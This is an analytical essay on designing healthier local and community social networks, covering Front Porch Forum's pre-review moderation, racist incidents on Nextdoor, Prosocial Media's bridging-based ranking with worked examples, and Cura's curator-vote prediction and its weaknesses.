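Michael and Valerie Wood-Lewis had the idea for Front Porch Forum in 2000, after they moved to Burlington, Vermont, and struggled to get to know their neighbours. According to *Solving Social Media's Local Paradox*, a 2022 essay in Stanford Social Innovation Review by the researchers Chand Rajendra-Nicolucci and Ethan Zuckerman, towns typically asked for a forum and paid a one-time fee, and two government grants later helped Front Porch Forum cover the whole state.

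People join the forum for the place where they live or work. Local networks of this kind usually require real names. About a dozen moderators, all living in Vermont, read every post before publication, according to PBS's *How a social network is bringing people together in increasingly divisive times*. They reject personal attacks and misinformation. Accepted posts go out together in an "issue" between once a week and three times a day, depending on how much members write.

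Everyone in a forum gets the same issue, so a post doesn't need to provoke replies to reach people. A member who reads that somebody returned a borrowed ladder can assume that many neighbours read it too. Stroud, Murray and Graham (2024) report in *Front Porch Forum* that 63% of the members they surveyed open every issue.

Their February 2023 survey drew 13,473 full or partial responses, from about 6% of the membership. Among each platform's users, 81% felt they could become better-informed citizens on Front Porch Forum, 32% on Nextdoor and 26% on Facebook. The table gives average agreement with four other statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

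| Statement | Front Porch Forum | Facebook | Nextdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel connected to my local area | 4.36 | 2.79 | 3.25 |
| People treat each other humanely | 4.07 | 2.41 | 3.03 |
| I feel connected to other people and groups | 3.75 | 3.46 | 2.88 |
| I am likely to have thoughtful conversations | 3.11 | 2.63 | 2.59 |

About 61% of respondents said that something on the forum had led them to attend a local event or public meeting in the past year or so, and 19% said it had led them to cooperate on a shared need, such as cleaning up a green space. But people who like a forum are more likely to answer a survey about it, and the study didn't compare these towns with similar ones that had no forum. Civic-minded people may also be more likely to join.

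Earlier surveys have the same weakness. Front Porch Forum's *New survey in Vermont reveals more trust among neighbors* (2018) reported that 69% of respondents knew most of their neighbours, while 26% of Americans could recognise most of theirs. Much of that gap could come from Vermont's small towns rather than the forum. Michael Wood-Lewis (2014) reported that 18% more members knew most of their neighbours after joining than before, but people get to know more neighbours over time anyway.

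Enthusiasm is a less convincing explanation for the differences between forums. After Stroud and colleagues accounted for other traits, members of the busiest forums gave an average rating of 3.55 out of 5, compared with 3.84 in the quietest. Members of forums with more positive posts also gave lower ratings, while those in forums where more posts broke the rules found the service slightly more useful. Residents may value some friction, or livelier places may have more to argue about.

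Moderators who reject whatever harms "community-building" could easily reject a fair complaint about the school board. Republicans rated the forum lower than Democrats did (3.52 against 3.68), although both ratings were positive. This small difference doesn't show that moderators are biased. Comparing rejection rates for similar posts by Republicans and Democrats would be a better test.

Paid review is also expensive. In 2022 the company had 24 full-time staff for 210,000 members, or one per 8,750. At that ratio, a platform with a billion members would need about 114,000 staff. The company paid its staff mostly from local advertising, with help from donations and from subscriptions for local politicians.

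### Nextdoor and the local paradox

Nextdoor, launched in 2011, also connects people who live near one another, but its volunteer moderators mostly deal with posts after they have appeared. Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman say that Nextdoor and Facebook rely on volunteers who got the role by being the first to create a group, and on contractors too far away to know whether a claim about a local tax is true.

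In one reported case, a Nextdoor post warned of Black people in Bethany Beach, Delaware. They were a woman and her daughter who had just arrived at their family's beach house, and someone had called the police about a break-in. In another case, neighbours described a man walking home late from work as a suspicious person casing houses. One neighbour said he had taken his gun and driven around to investigate, and others cheered him on. After the police killing of George Floyd, many users reported that moderators had deleted posts supporting local protests and left racist ones up.

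A network grounded in real places and relationships can be just as toxic as a global one, though people expect it to be healthier. Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman call this the local paradox. Arguments about schools and crime are heated because these issues affect people's lives directly, and many have become tied to national politics. The consequences can also be worse, since a neighbour who believes a false accusation knows where the accused person lives.

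Local ties may not protect good conduct, because reporting "suspicious" strangers can itself be a local norm. Members learn it from each other's posts and reward it with thanks, so more contact among the same neighbours could strengthen it.

These cases show that local networks can do serious harm, but not how often they do. In the Vermont survey, Nextdoor users rated fellow members as more humane than Facebook users rated theirs, though only 1,224 people rated Nextdoor. *The Digital Community Centers of the 21st Century?* (Thomsen, Steinitz and colleagues, 2025) mapped about 9,000 Danish Facebook groups and studied them as "friendlier spaces" for civic life. Groups on the same platform can evidently differ greatly.

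Local groups can also leave residents unsure what is happening. The media researcher Steen Steensen spent a combined year in Frederiksberg in Denmark and Ringwood in England, where social media had largely replaced local journalism. In NordMedia Network's *New Book Takes on Local Communities Dominated by Social Media* (2026), he calls the result "casual democracy", in which information arrives in fragments, informal power shapes what people see, and residents assume they will hear about anything important. In an earlier article on the research, *Dealing With Covid-19 in Casual Democracies* (2023), he writes that it is hard to predict who will dominate local debate or whose interests they serve.

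People can therefore mistake the norms of a few frequent posters for those of the whole town. But Steensen studied only two places, and both had lost most of their local journalism. That loss might have caused the same confusion without Facebook.

### Place, review and pace

Front Porch Forum and Nextdoor are both local, so locality can't explain why the forum has a better reputation. They differ in who moderates and when, how quickly posts appear, how they make money and where their members live. Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman ask whether the forum owes its success to northern New England's customs and relative homogeneity. They think its approach could work anywhere if the people running a network are local and trusted. Their own network in Amherst, Massachusetts, hosted dozens of comments about a park, none of them toxic, but it was a weak test of the approach because the few people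 who took part were polite.

Slowing the pace of posts could limit arguments even without moderation. Two neighbours who each answer within ten minutes can exchange 18 angry messages in three hours. If posts appear once a day, the same exchange takes 18 days, and most people would give up or talk in person. However, the delay also holds up urgent requests for help.

Reviewing posts before publication keeps bad ones from becoming examples to others. If conditional cooperators respond to the conduct they see, they should behave better in a reviewed forum, because the posts they see there should be more orderly than members' first drafts. Review also takes time, so it usually delays posts.

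To separate the effect of review from that of delay, a network could randomly assign towns to four versions of the same forum: instant posting without review, a delay until evening without review, review with immediate release, and review with a delay until evening. It could then count attacks, replies and offers of help, including those in drafts that moderators rejected. To measure the effect of locality, it would also need forums with the same moderators and pace whose members live far apart.

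### How Prosocial Media would infer and label communities

Unlike towns, the communities on a large platform have no mapped boundaries, so the platform would have to identify them from data. In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) propose a feed that does this and then ranks posts by their role in each community.

The platform could detect communities from whom people follow, which groups they have joined, what they like or vote down, what they watch and what they write. All of these can mislead. Lists of groups are incomplete, for example, and people who like the same posts may never have met. People with shared tastes aren't necessarily a local community, because they may not notice when one of them fails to report a fix. Weyl and colleagues would therefore ask people whether they want to join or stay in the communities the system detects.

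Each post would carry a label showing which communities accept or dispute it, such as "Americans agree on" or "Americans are debating". The same post might be widely accepted among Republicans but disputed among Americans as a whole. Readers could use the "debating" label to open a summary of the arguments and see leading posts from each side.

A post is *bridging* if it wins approval across groups that often disagree. X uses this idea in Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts. According to *Bridging Systems* (2023), X displays a note only if people with a range of viewpoints have rated it helpful. *Bridging Systems* also cites research suggesting that indiscriminately showing people posts from their opponents can worsen relations, so bridging requires more than showing people a wider variety of posts.

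*Balancing* means giving the main sides of a dispute a fair share of attention. The score for a post in one community combines the two:

community score = interest × the larger of (bridging strength, divisive strength)

A post's divisive strength is how characteristic it is of one side. The system multiplies each community's score for a post by the user's devotion to that community and by a weight that the community can raise by paying or accepting advertisements. It adds the results to a similar score for the user personally and gives each post attention in proportion to its total.

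### Two communities and three posts

This example uses invented numbers and omits the personal score for simplicity. Ana belongs to a repair forum and to her town. Her devotion is 0.6 to the forum and 0.4 to the town, and both communities have a weight of 1. The forum has two equally large camps, one that prefers original parts and one that prefers cheap copies. The town has two political camps.

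Weyl and colleagues don't specify a formula for bridging, so this example calculates bridging strength by multiplying the support in the two camps, much as the discussion platform Polis does. Divisive strength is the difference in support between the camps. Each score in the table is interest multiplied by the larger of the two strengths.

| Post | Support in the forum's camps | Forum score | Support in the town's camps | Town score | Share of Ana's feed |
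|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member reports a fix | 90%, 90% | 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65 | 80%, 80% | 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.06 | 38% |
| "Cheap copies are a con" | 90%, 20% | 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 | 50%, 50% | 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 35% |
| Flood clean-up on Saturday | 80%, 80% | 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.06 | 90%, 80% | 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.65 | 27% |

The post reporting a fix ranks first and is labelled as one the forum agrees on. The post attacking cheap copies ranks just below it, because a strongly divisive post can score as well as a widely accepted one. If more replies raised the forum's interest in the attack from 0.9 to 1, it would overtake the fix. Engagement can therefore still affect the ranking through the measure of interest. The attack's label and a post from the other camp should make the quarrel less harmful.

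The label's accuracy depends on how well the platform identifies the opposing camps. Suppose it wrongly divides the forum into people who mend phones and people who mend washing machines, and each opinion is as common in one group as in the other. Support for the attack would then be 55% in both groups, so the system would find no gap and label the post as something the forum agrees on. Members who use cheap copies would wrongly conclude that everyone disapproves of them.

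That error could change how members behave. An accurate label could have an equally large effect. It might help people abandon a rule that each of them privately dislikes, much as learning everyone's preferences did for most groups in Andreoni and colleagues' colour-choosing game.

### Who speaks for a community, and who pays

A community in this design needs an administrator whom the platform accepts as legitimate. A city government could represent a city, but a protest movement may have no obvious leader. Members could vote to replace an administrator, with a threshold high enough to make removal by a brief campaign difficult. That threshold would also keep an unpopular administrator in place when a large minority wanted a replacement.

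The administrator can then buy attention. If Ana's town doubled its weight from 1 to 2, the flood clean-up's share of the feed would rise from 27% to 40% and overtake both repair posts, even though nobody had become more interested in it. Weyl and colleagues want platforms to subsidise communities that can't pay, but the platform would choose which ones deserved help.

Dissenters' posts could go unseen because the system considers only two to seven main subgroups within each community. A woman who is almost alone in opposing her village's travel rule neither belongs to one of these subgroups nor bridges them, so her post would score poorly however important it was. New members would also start with little reputation, which people in this design spend to get their posts an initial audience. Weyl and colleagues suggest giving newcomers some reputation once they verify their identity, and redistributing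 some from established members. People with good reason to hide their identity may not want to verify it.

Bridging also gives cheats a reason to pose as opponents. If the camp that uses cheap copies has ten members and two of them support the attack, ten fake accounts that also support it could raise the camp's support from 20% to 60%. Bridging strength would rise from 0.18 to 0.54, the gap would shrink to 0.30, and the label would change from debate to agreement. Checking identities would make this harder but would reduce privacy somewhat.

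To protect communities from outside crowds, the proposal would have users post into particular communities, and the platform could block direct resharing to others. This would stop a joke among repairers from becoming a national argument, but people who don't know the forum exists would also miss its useful repair advice.

Weyl and colleagues describe their design as speculative and untested. They note that social capital, the trust and relationships the design aims to build, can serve bad ends. In Weimar Germany, the Nazi party tended to consolidate power faster in regions with more social capital. They suggest starting with trials that show labels to some users, rank posts for a few communities, and measure whether people become more accurate about what others think. This measure would test perceived norms more directly than counting clicks.

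### A trial of bridging posts

A more recent trial tested part of this approach without organising feeds around communities. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared alternative rankings and, according to its subtitle, reduced polarisation without sacrificing engagement. One ranking, Diverse Approval, collected posts from politicians, news outlets and other sources every six hours and kept those that software classified as civic, bridging and of national interest.

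The system then replaced civic posts in people's feeds with recent ones from this collection. If civic posts made up less than 15% of a feed, it added more. For instance, a feed of 40 posts with two civic ones would need five more to reach 15%.

Diverse Approval shows that software can find bridging posts and put them into existing feeds. But the posts must be of national interest, which works against attention to local matters. If the software classed a neighbour's post about a council meeting as civic, it might replace that post with one from a national politician. People could become less hostile to the other party and still see fewer of their neighbours' posts. A trial for local communities would have to select posts that bridge divisions within each town, and perhaps few towns produce enough of them.

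### Ranking by the predicted votes of curators

*Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) gives a community more direct control over its feed. An administrator picks members as curators and sets the share of them who must approve of a post (50% is recommended). To predict each curator's vote, the software uses the post's text and author, the curator's past votes, and other members' votes on the post. Posts that pass appear in the main feed, while the rest wait "backstage", where members can still read and vote on them. Each new vote updates the predictions.

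When there are ten curators, Cura can show a post to everyone after two real upvotes and three predicted ones. This means curators don't have to read everything, so Cura costs much less than review by paid staff. Someone still has to browse the unreleased posts backstage, or good ones may never get enough votes to be released.

He and colleagues trained and tested Cura on nearly two million past Reddit votes. The most active 10% of voters had cast 86% of them, so ordinary voting reflects a small group's taste. Cura correctly predicted about 82% of individual votes, compared with 66% for a method that assumed everyone voted with the majority. Its accuracy was 62% for people with one earlier vote and 73% for those with ten, so it represents infrequent voters less reliably than active ones.

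With an 80% success rate, Cura's predictions are less reliable when curators are closely divided. Suppose that four of ten curators would upvote a post, that each prediction has an 80% chance of being right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that the system predicts at least five upvotes and wrongly releases the post is about 46%. If only one curator would upvote it, the chance falls to about 7%. Cura is therefore better at holding back posts that nearly all curators dislike than at judging posts that divide them.

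The choice of curators visibly changed the feed. In one test, 20 people saw pairs of feeds from the same subreddit and, 85% of the time, correctly identified the one that a particular group had curated. He et al. also checked 1,500 posts from r/teenagers for slurs, personal attacks and other widely recognised violations.

| How the feed chose posts | Share of posts that broke a norm | 95% confidence interval |
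|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Reddit votes | 5.60% | 4.49% to 6.89% |
| All members with at least five votes as curators | 3.51% | 2.36% to 5.00% |
| Active upvoters from r/LesbianActually as curators | 2.48% | 1.39% to 4.05% |

The reduction is promising, but the first two ranges overlap. Because the test reused old posts, it couldn't show whether members of a curated community would behave better, protest or leave. The violations also don't include breaches of local customs. When somebody asks for help, Cura can't predict whether that person will later report the fix.

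Curators could still strengthen such a custom by favouring finished threads. If half of all threads end with a report and the feed shows those threads three times as often as others, 75% of the threads that members see will be finished. A conditional cooperator who reports only when at least 60% of the threads they see are finished would then keep reporting. This selection creates the same bias that makes a hostile feed misleading, though members may like its purpose here. Curators should at least tell them that the feed is selective.

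Curators have the most power over people who disagree with them. When He and colleagues used members of r/Feminism and r/MensRights as curators for r/teenagers, the two groups produced clearly different feeds from the same posts. Members whom the curators dislike could go on posting backstage without knowing how few people would ever see their posts. He and colleagues argue that naming curators at least makes explicit a choice that today's platforms leave to whoever votes most. They suggest electing curators and choosing people with different views. They also suggest hiding individual votes from the public to protect curators from harassment, although this makes it harder for members to hold curators to account.

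Cura learns to ignore members whose votes don't help predict the curators' votes, which should defeat a crude attempt to upvote spam. But a patient attacker could exploit the way it learns from trusted members by voting like the curators for months and then changing sides. In a simulation where the 50 members most similar to a target user all voted against that user's real preference, the system's accuracy eventually fell almost to zero.

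Cura is poorly suited to very small communities. He et al. recommend training it on at least 2,000 votes and say that a close-knit group of fewer than 50 people may need little curation. In r/ScienceFacts, which had only 137 votes, the system did no better than chance.

### Dense groups with few links between them

*Better Network Topologies for Social Networks*, a short online post, makes a simpler proposal that leaves ranking aside and organises people into dense groups of up to a few hundred, loosely linked to each other. Members would have contact with other groups only at certain times and under agreed rules. The post argues that people who all know one another trust each other more and restrain extreme voices. It gives no data or formal model to support this intuition, and the local paradox is good reason to doubt that familiarity is enough. Commenters compare the idea with group chats,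 Discord servers and Mastodon.

Spencer's model of cooperation can at least show why group size matters. The table gives the chance that cooperation survives a temporary shock in a single group where everyone observes everyone else and has a threshold of 60%.

| Chance that each person defects | Group of 10 | Group of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 51% | 92% |
| 50% | 17% | 0.2% |

A large group's share of defectors stays close to the average, which makes the group safer than a small one in a moderate shock but almost certain to fail in a severe one. Among many small groups, a few would probably survive a severe shock by chance. A network of groups with several hundred members each could therefore look stable for years and then lose cooperation nearly everywhere at once.

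People also can't observe 200 others equally well, and most belong to several groups. Groups with only loose formal connections may therefore overlap heavily in practice.

Separating communities completely would also have drawbacks. *Internet Community Design*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues that isolated small groups may invent something valuable and then lose it, while connecting everyone to everyone recreates one huge community. It proposes that small groups talk quickly and informally, and that members promote the best results to larger and slower groups until a few reach everyone. On Reddit, for instance, a chat might become a post, then a wiki page, then a post in a bigger subreddit.

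Such a ladder could carry a good repair guide to millions of people without disrupting the forum's daily conversation. But the last step in the essay's example is r/all, which could send a crowd back to the guide's original forum. A community could reduce this risk by publishing a copy elsewhere and letting readers comment there. It would then gain fewer new members, and the outsiders who most wanted to learn its customs would have fewer chances to meet the people who follow them.
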